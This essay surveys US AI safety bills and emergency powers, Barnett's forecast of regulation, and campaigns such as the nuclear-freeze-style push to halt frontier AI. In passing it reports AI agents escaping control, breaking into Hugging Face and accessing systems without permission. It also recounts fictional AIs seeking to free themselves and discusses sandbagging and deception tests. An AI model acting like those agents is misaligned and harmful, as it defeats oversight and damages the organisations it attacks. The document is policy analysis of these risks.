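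A mandatory rule also changes the incentives in a race, because a company loses less by being careful, and its caution achieves more, when its rivals have to be careful too. The administration can fairly answer that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese rivals. The strength of that answer depends on the rule, since an annual audit takes a developer little time, while a ban on training could make it lose its lead.

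### Five bills, from existing agencies to a new one

The table lists the bills from most to least reliant on existing agencies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes all five.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who holds the power | What triggers it | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer) | Proposed | NIST, the standards agency | No trigger; NIST writes standards for organisations that use AI agents | Loss of control, poor security |
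| SAFE AI Act (Warner) | Proposed in a July policy framework | NIST | Testing of AI models; a ban on software meant to bypass safety controls | Misuse, unsafe models |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Introduced 23 July | Department of Homeland Security | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Introduced 23 July, in committee | Commerce Department, with a new under secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Both |
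| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Introduced in September in both houses | A new federal agency | A model that meets the bill's definition of superintelligence | Mainly loss of control |

None of the five is law, and the accord is a signed promise. The executive orders of 2 June and 29 September are in force, but they direct federal agencies and place no safety duties on developers.

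The two NIST bills fit most easily into ordinary regulation. Despite its name, the Stop Rogue AI Act would mostly have NIST document good security practices for agents, with several layers of protection in case one fails. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same kind of engineering. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would go further by having NIST lead a process to test and verify the models themselves. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the Energy Department a similar job, including testing for loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued.

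Senate leaders were working on a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a legal duty to design their models to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, the bill would be precautionary but would follow normal procedure. By mid-September, the senators hadn't published a text and were still arguing over who would test the models.

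### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, developed it from a 269-page draft they released in June. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, welcomed the bill in the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) for recognising that frontier AI needs "dedicated oversight".

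The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license private inspectors, which it calls independent verification organisations. Trahan argued that this would keep AI safety in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Placing the office in an existing department also comes closer to the White House's demand for no new rulemaking body than creating a separate agency would.

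The bill defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California's SB 53 does, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office explains how an emergency order would work:

1. An inspector who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order that restricts or suspends the model's development, release or internal use. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order lasts 45 days.
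3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

The first two orders together could therefore stop a model for 135 days. Each violation of an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

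The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a looser trigger than the word "imminent" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might well require more urgency.

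But the emergency power would also limit the government. It would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials acting on those grounds would have to give specific reasons, meet deadlines and defend the order before a judge. Their June letter to Anthropic didn't give specific reasons. Officials might still try to use export controls by describing their concern as national security instead.

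### What the inspectors would measure

The FRONTIER Act would apply its duties in tiers. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report serious incidents. If it also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years, it would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The framework would have to meet minimum federal requirements, so a company couldn't satisfy the law by promising very little, as it can in California. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed inspector with continuing access to their records.

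The inspector would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines this as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected harm:

B > q × L

where *B* is the expected benefit, *q* is the probability of a catastrophe and *L* is the loss it would cause. A model worth $50 billion to society could therefore carry almost a 5% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. The more useful a model is, the more danger the standard allows. Inspectors would also have to estimate *q*, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do reliably for an AI catastrophe.

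The bill gives inspectors a good reason to be strict. An inspector could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. An ordinary auditor who depends on a client's fees has more reason to be lenient.

The incident rules might have made the most difference in 2026. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident even if no one gets hurt, whereas SB 53 requires that someone be hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI might have had to tell the Commerce Department in early July that agents had taken over one of its internal systems. That would depend on what "loss of control" means, which the bill's definitions leave out. The takeover probably counts in the everyday sense, but nothing that happened that summer meets the strict definition in Bengio's safety report.

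An emergency order would have been much harder to justify before the attack. The secretary would have had to find that agents which had hurt nobody posed a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

### The kill switch

The AI Kill Switch Act revives a requirement that California dropped after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing to train. They would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, the homeland security secretary could order them to do so after an incident, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company without a working switch could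 face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order up to $20 million.

This bill addresses loss of control more directly than any other that would use existing agencies. One of its triggers is damage caused by "unintended conduct", according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, so officials wouldn't have to look for a wrongdoer. Another trigger, loss of control, doesn't require any deaths or damage.

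The bill would have done little to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI could stop its agents but wasn't watching them. Tom's Hardware describes the shutdown power as covering deployed models, so the bill might not apply to an unreleased research model like the one most of those agents ran on. A developer also can't shut down copies of a model on other people's computers, whether an agent put them there or a user downloaded an open-weight model.

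### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Of the five bills, theirs is the closest to the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, but it would bind only the United States. The administration's argument about China is strongest against this bill, since even Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company might catch up within about six months.

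Defining superintelligence is another difficulty. Scher and colleagues reserve the word for an AI that could destroy humanity. Sanders and Casar's definition includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secure systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to switch the system off. OpenAI's agents have already shown that they can get into secure systems without permission. The ban could cover models that companies already sell if meeting one criterion were enough, but requiring all of them could let developers argue for years over whether a model qualified.

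Trump's order of 29 September added to the confusion over the term by telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It also told them to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The executive branch now uses the phrase even for customer service chatbots, while Congress uses it for a threat to civilisation.

### AI systems that help build their successors

Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would make developers disclose recursive self-improvement and have it audited. The term means using AI systems to develop their own successors, with few people involved. The new version would also require companies to report more kinds of incidents. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

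Self-improvement matters mostly to people who fear loss of control. If models do much of the research, fewer people will understand how the next model works, and abilities may advance faster than anyone can test them. A flaw in one model could also pass into its successor. This could all happen inside a company before it releases anything, so rules about customers' use of AI would come too late.

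Trahan's version would still let the research go ahead, while Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Disclosure is the more modest first step, and officials would need the information anyway to decide whether a ban made sense.

### Whether federal law should override the states

The longest-running dispute is over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt at pre-emption, in a defence bill, also failed (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered too burdensome,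 according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue.

The White House argues that companies developing AI operate across state lines, that their work affects foreign policy, and that fifty different sets of rules would slow them down. This is a reasonable case for national rules, but a weaker one for overriding state laws before those rules exist.

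As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. It targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI. The June draft limited pre-emption to three years, and Roll Call reported the same limit for the July bill, but the summary from Trahan's office includes no time limit.

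The federal rules would be stricter in several respects than the ones they replaced. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored its own framework for a month could owe $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million for one violation. The states' larger loss would be the power to respond to new dangers. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, neither the under secretary nor the states could extend these duties to those companies without a new act of Congress.

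Technology trade groups supported the June draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, criticised its pre-emption clause. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Lieu and the other leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so states such as California could go further. That should win over many Democrats, but it gives up the uniform rules that companies and the White House want most. Democrats will control both chambers from January but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

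### Which committee gets AI

Congress is also divided over who should write the law. The June draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have had to consider it, so its drafters split it up. None of the bills the House science committee approved in July had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act went to the energy and commerce committee. Obernolte, who was hoping for a hearing there in November, called the process "frustratingly slow."

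A single AI committee could shorten this. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out in the House. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. They also have a defensible reason to oppose it, since the members who know banking or energy law are on the existing committees. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position.

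More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They want it to investigate the cause whenever an AI system malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, so its members will have to rely on what companies and officials choose to tell them.

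## Whether governments act without a safety movement

House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus in November 2026, just after an election in which candidates across the country argued about AI. Matthew Barnett had forecast this kind of interest three years earlier. He expected politicians to regulate AI because voters and experts would worry about it, with or without a campaign. He therefore advised people who feared loss of control to work less on getting rules passed and more on making them good.

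### The assumption of an inattentive humanity

Barnett noticed that many stories about AI catastrophe assume hardly anyone outside a small circle of researchers will react as AI systems become more dangerous. He called this the "assumption of an inattentive humanity" and thought the events of 2023 had refuted it.

One of his examples was a 2022 story by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn. In the story, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people. One model tries to start a cult that will free it from its data centre, and another hacks a large computing cluster and contacts strangers. People worry for a few days and then forget, as they do after an oil spill. Hobbhahn reasoned that people would keep reacting to news in the same way even as AI changed.

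Stefan Schubert, who had warned in 2016 against assuming that people will sleepwalk into disasters, found this implausible. People understand oil spills and don't expect one spill to lead to many worse ones. An AI incident would frighten them more, he argued, because it would involve a new technology that few people understand and that gets more powerful every year. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's case. That year President Biden signed his executive order on AI, Britain held its summit, Congress held hearings and leading scientists warned of extinction, all while AI was still fairly harmless.

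The Hugging Face break-in was another test of the disagreement, because it resembled one of the incidents Hobbhahn had imagined and killed nobody. News reports were still citing it more than four months later, so Schubert was right that people would remember it. Hobbhahn may still be right that incentives would stay the same, since Congress had passed no law in response.

Barnett also argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2017 that there would be "no fire alarm" for human-level AI. A fire alarm lets everybody know that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving the building. Yudkowsky thought no event would do this for AI. Scientists would accept that such a system was near only once they could see how to build it, and by then it would be too late. In a 2011 debate, he had described a small team in a basement whose program improves itself within weeks or hours.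 Governments would have little reason to regulate such a team, because little would happen until the end.

Large companies sell each new AI model to the public, and the models' failures make the news, so development has looked nothing like the secret basement project once imagined. The fire alarm argument, that no event will convince everyone of the danger, has held up better than that scenario. Many people took what happened in July as an alarm, but President Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson still played down the warnings after the summer's incidents.

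### The forecast for 2035

Barnett gave a 60 to 90% probability that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. If AI had transformed the economy by then, he raised the range to 75 to 94%. He gave examples of what officials might require:

- testing the model in a realistic simulation;
- altering its weights to make it "drunk", then questioning it in varied situations;
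- asking a separate model to act as a lie detector;
- examining its internal workings for hidden motives;
- making many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one exposes the others.

These are tests for misalignment, so Barnett expected ordinary politics to deal with loss of control as well as misuse. He assumed that AI would improve gradually over years, which would give researchers time to demonstrate the problems and officials time to tighten the rules. He argued that officials often take expert advice and that most people would naturally care about not being killed by AI.

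Barnett worried more about bad rules than about a lack of rules. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act with support from both parties. One clause made it illegal to get around copy protection, even for people who copied nothing unlawfully. Some critics believe the clause discouraged research on encryption and made computers less secure. Barnett feared that frightened legislators would make similar mistakes with AI, so he preferred rules that start modestly and get stricter as evidence builds up.

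Barnett, who has since co-founded an AI company, went further in later writing, arguing that governments usually regulate new technologies too heavily and would probably do the same with AI. He found it hard to name one technology that was clearly underregulated. A critic suggested synthetic biology, which is a good example because it took 24 years to get even a partial rule on DNA orders.

### Attention, laws and working tests

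Barnett was right about attention. AI safety has reached presidents, parliaments and election campaigns.

Barnett's predictions about enacted rules have a mixed record. He called Biden's order a clear sign that society would take the risk seriously, but President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three states have since passed laws that name loss of control, but by early December 2026 the federal bills were still pending. The state laws let developers choose their own tests, so none of them requires any of the tests on Barnett's list. The European code of practice is more demanding, but it can't show whether a forecast about the United States was right.

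It would be too early to mark him down for this. Suppose that the true probability of such a rule before 2035 is *P*, spread evenly over the eleven years from his forecast. The chance of seeing no rule in the first three years is then

(1 − P)^(3/11)

That is 78% if *P* is 60%, and 53% if *P* is 90%, so an empty record after three years was the more likely result anywhere in his range. People who bet on such questions were optimistic too. Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* lists an 82% forecast that the US will have rules before 2035 that include ways to uncover deception.

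The evidence is weakest on whether the rules would work. When Barnett asked Oliver Habryka which policies he didn't expect governments to adopt, Habryka named tests that would still work on a model that was hiding its aims. Nobody has shown that such a test exists, and AISI's search for sandbagging could have missed a model that didn't reveal that it intended to sandbag. Barnett never claimed his examples were foolproof, so he could be right that governments will act even if legislators require tests that a capable model would pass by hiding its aims.

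His fear of clumsy rules has come true at least once, when the June export control order led Anthropic to switch off two models. The state laws, by contrast, require too little.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

Even a perfect score on the forecast wouldn't show that campaigners were unnecessary. If *a* is the probability of a good rule with a safety movement and *b* is the probability without one, the movement contributes

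a − b

Barnett's figure is an estimate of *a*, because the movement exists. His advice to worry less about whether regulation happens depends on *b* being nearly as high. When another commenter raised this problem at the time, Barnett answered that a forecast for a world without the movement would have little value, since the movement's members would certainly intervene. That answer is reasonable for someone placing bets but not for someone deciding whether to fund a campaign.

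Barnett's evidence on *b* was that governments became interested in 2023, soon after ChatGPT and similar products impressed the public, and he saw no special push by campaigners that would explain the timing. Several readers disagreed. One wrote that the year's policies "did not 'just happen'" and that people worried about AI safety had put enormous work into them.

Places where the movement had little influence are a better test. China introduced rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI in 2022 and 2023, though fear of extinction from AI was less common there. The generative AI rules required companies to try to provoke bad outputs from their models before release. The European Commission also proposed its AI Act before most politicians had heard of existential risk. Governments will evidently regulate AI without a safety movement. But the Chinese tests weren't designed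 to find catastrophic risks, and the original European proposal mostly treated AI as a product with risky uses.

The same contrast appears within the Biden administration. In 2022, his officials published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions. Biden's order a year later also covered models that evade human oversight. One of Barnett's readers thought that without people worried about existential risk, the order would have looked more like the blueprint. That seems likely, and it suggests that *b* was high for AI rules in general and much lower for rules about loss of control.

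### From the pause letter to Pacing the Frontier

The movement began its public campaign with open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Developers ignored it. That May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was easy for them to sign because it asked for no particular policy.

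In late 2025 the same institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) lists Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the conservative activist Steve Bannon among hundreds of prominent supporters. The institute then ran an $8 million advertising campaign with the message "regulate AI". The narrators of the two advertisements Combs describes talk about children, creativity and work, but not about systems escaping control.

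*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) widened the alliance again in March. Its supporters include the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, and campaign groups such as Pause AI. Another supporter, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September.

Employees of frontier AI developers signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 of their signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories thought AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for slowing development, but they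 didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

This restraint attracted signatures but disappointed some campaigners. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomed the letter but dismissed a "pause button" as an idea that appeals mainly because nobody can object to it. The criticism is a little unfair, because if companies slow down only when their rivals do, they need a way to check on one another, and the letter asked for one.

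Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, warning that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay early training of its next model by six weeks and had paused general releases of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei also asked for compulsory testing by government agencies or outside organisations.

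Most campaigners want a halt to AI development, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Anthropic's CEO calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. His company had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before, which gave him a strong reason to continue.

### Irreplaceable and the demand for a freeze

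Irreplaceable, a campaign group that launched in August 2026, wants a "slowdown" to prevent AI that threatens humanity's existence. It also wants ordinary people to have "a say" in how companies use AI and "a stake" in the resulting economy. It called a national walkout for 20 October. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including Public Citizen, National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. According to the Associated Press, at the start of December the group began a campaign costing at least $1 million for a halt to all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

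Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* explains how the group hopes to turn existing anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and children's safety into political power. It would build a coalition in 2027, question every candidate in 2028 and push a new president and Congress to act in 2029, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. This timetable is realistic for a federal law but may be too slow for the danger, since Paul Christiano thinks an AI system could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

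Some critics doubt that the group is a popular movement. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that the group offered organisers $2,000 a week, named no donors and shared a strategist with the Center for AI Safety. Protos covers cryptocurrency and is openly hostile to effective altruism, the charitable movement that funds much AI safety work. Paid organisers are normal in American politics, but secrecy about donors is a fair complaint. The link to the Center for AI Safety also matters, because a protest that the safety movement organised can't be evidence of what the public would have done by itself.

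### What the nuclear freeze achieved

Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, started the original freeze campaign with a four-page proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea spread quickly, according to The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, which is adapted from a book that argues for stopping the AI companies. In 1980, the year the campaign began, 59% of voters in three Massachusetts districts approved the freeze, and later ballots on it covered about a third of the American electorate. Around a million people marched in New York in 1982, and polls put support for a freeze by both countries at 70% or more.

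The nuclear freeze campaign never achieved a freeze. The House passed a symbolic resolution supporting one in 1983, by 278 votes to 149. Walter Mondale, who also supported a freeze, then lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan in the 1984 presidential election. One of the campaign's founders later regretted allying with Democrats who had joined mainly out of dislike for Reagan, because the alliance had turned a bipartisan cause into a partisan one.

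But Reagan changed his language, and later his policy. In April 1982 he told protesters on the radio, "I'm with you". He and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons in 1986 and signed the missile treaty in 1987. The two countries eventually cut their arsenals by more than 80%, much further than a freeze would have gone. The historian Henry Maar credits both leaders but argues that public pressure made the peace of the late 1980s possible.

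How much the campaign contributed is uncertain. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, after the campaign had peaked, and a different Soviet leader might have offered Reagan nothing. *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, also affected Reagan, leaving him "greatly depressed" when he saw it in 1983. The best evidence that the campaign had an influence comes from inside his government. William Clark, his national security adviser, thought the movement might be the administration's most important national security challenge, and wrote that officials should hide that activists had their attention. Historians have no comparable private record for AI yet.

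Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, thinks the freeze precedent counts against the campaigners and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze an idea of "unmatched strategic vacuity". Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that American promises to defend allies did more than any treaty, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to stop those allies from building nuclear bombs. If the same is true of AI, pressure on allies and rivals would matter more than a popular demand for a pause.

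Forsberg's proposal bound both superpowers from the start, so opponents couldn't easily call it surrender. Irreplaceable is seeking an American law, so it will have to answer the administration's argument about China, which a proposal for both countries would partly avoid. It also risks repeating the mistake of 1984, because many of its partners are progressive groups, whereas the superintelligence statement and the March declaration attracted prominent conservatives too.

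### Data centres, jobs and the election

Campaigners made AI an election issue, but so did companies, by building huge data centres near towns that didn't want them. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that voters in November approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres. The measure in Kansas banned a type of battery storage, so not all of them were about AI. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders gave a different count, 46 out of 47 communities.

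The exit poll figures below come from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The August survey comes from Talking Points Memo, and the AP-NORC result comes from the Associated Press.

| Poll (2026) | People asked | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers, August | 1,000 adults, nationally representative | A data centre in their community | 65% opposed |
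| Same survey | Same adults | Their reasons, in their own words | Environment 28%, quality of life 15%, distrust of AI and the industry 13%, utility costs 10% |
| AP-NORC, September | American adults | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" |
| NBC exit poll, November | Midterm voters | Importance of data centres to their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% a "major" factor |
| Same exit poll | Midterm voters | A new data centre in their community | 76% would oppose it |

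The AP-NORC poll measures worry about AI most directly, though people might think AI is moving too fast because they worry about their jobs or their children's homework. The exit poll is harder to interpret because Lau and colleagues describe its question as covering "AI and data centers" together. Someone who cared only about water supplies would give the same answer as someone who feared extinction. The August survey separates the reasons, and only 13% of people mentioned distrust of AI or its makers.

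With 1,000 people, the margin of error on the 65% is about

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3 percentage points

so a majority clearly opposed data centres. Among Republicans the figure was 52%. If the sample included about 300 of them, the margin for that group would be nearly six points, and it's uncertain whether most Republicans were opposed.

Local objections to data centres overlap with fear of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose a data centre nearby. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings represented fears of losing work to AI and paying more for energy. A data centre is also one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on.

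The Democrats' victory is weaker evidence of a mandate to regulate AI. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, and voters' main complaints were about prices, tariffs, immigration enforcement and military action against Iran. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to favour Democrats even after the researchers allowed for party and ideology, but this doesn't show that data centres changed their votes. Campaigners did try to influence the result. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who wouldn't commit to safety regulation. Irreplaceable can't have caused most of the opposition to data centres, because the group was only just starting when the August survey found that opposition.

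This anger may not produce rules about loss of control. Limits on new data centres would slow the training of larger models, as campaigners want, but they wouldn't make a developer contain the agents it already has. A legislator could satisfy most of these voters with cheaper electricity and a data-centre moratorium. Irreplaceable is betting that a coalition built on those grievances will still insist on a rule against catastrophic AI when Congress starts to bargain.

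### Distraction and backlash

Critics of the safety movement often say that talk of extinction distracts politicians from harms AI is already doing, such as discrimination, fraud and job losses. The British government did drop bias from its institute's work while keeping catastrophic risks, but ministers made that choice and gave crime and national security as their reasons. The White House's March framework was almost entirely about present harms.

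Recent campaigns have mostly combined extinction risk with more immediate harms. Sanders named jobs, privacy, children and extinction in one Senate speech on 2 December, and compared AI companies to a toy manufacturer whose products injure children (see Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026)). This approach answers the charge that extinction risk distracts from immediate harms fairly well, but it also makes it harder to tell which of his concerns wins support.

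Other critics think that frightening people backfires. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how language affects public opinion, argues in The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* that people who hear about an unavoidable apocalypse conclude that nothing can be done. The institute also argues that describing AI agents as characters with motives draws attention to catching the agent and away from regulating the company that built it. It would rather call AI a product that people design and governments can regulate.

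The freeze campaign suggests that fear doesn't always discourage people. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the most important problem nearly quadrupled to 24% between July and December 1983, probably because of *The Day After*. But the campaign already had a simple demand when the film appeared. Campaigners can therefore follow FrameWorks' advice and still warn about extinction, as long as they also propose something a government can do.

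The backlash against warnings about AI is easier to document among politicians and companies than among the public. Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun both took part in it. Gallup found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Years of warnings haven't visibly made the public dismiss the risks, though ordinary experience with AI may explain the rise better than the warnings do.

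### Incidents and prepared proposals

The timing of federal action in 2026 suggests that it was mainly a response to events. The White House ignored loss of control in March, AI agents attacked several organisations over the summer, and in September the White House accord covered unintended hacking. No open letter had produced a change that quickly. According to Free Beacon, Trump moved from a hands-off approach to limiting model releases for a different reason, which was how good the models had become at hacking. That is a fear of misuse, and it did not need a safety movement to arise.

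Some of the policy work came before the incidents, so they can't explain all of it. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI proposed a federal framework in early June, the same week that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a draft bill. Their later FRONTIER Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, the successor to a bill that the Center for AI Safety's political arm had sponsored. Campaigners and state legislators had already worked out a definition that included escape from control when the break-in at Hugging Face made members of Congress look for one.

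The safety movement also helped turn the break-in into a public issue. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it, but the outside researchers who explained what the agents were doing came from METR and Redwood Research, which existed because people had worried about such behaviour for years. Without them, the public might have heard only OpenAI's account. This is consistent with Barnett's theory, since he expected officials to rely on experts, but he gives less weight to where the experts come from and who pays them while nobody in government is interested.

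Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, expect a much worse incident to force the government to act. In their interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they describe a scenario in which a rogue AI cuts power to 93 million people for a month and causes two million deaths. They think Trump would then negotiate a slowdown directly with China's president, Xi Jinping. They consider a formal treaty unrealistic because the Senate would have to ratify it.

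In their account, fear rather than a campaign would bring the two leaders together. But Trump would immediately want proof that China had stopped, and Jeremie Harris says the technology to verify that with confidence doesn't exist yet. Someone would have to develop it before the disaster, when few voters are asking for it.
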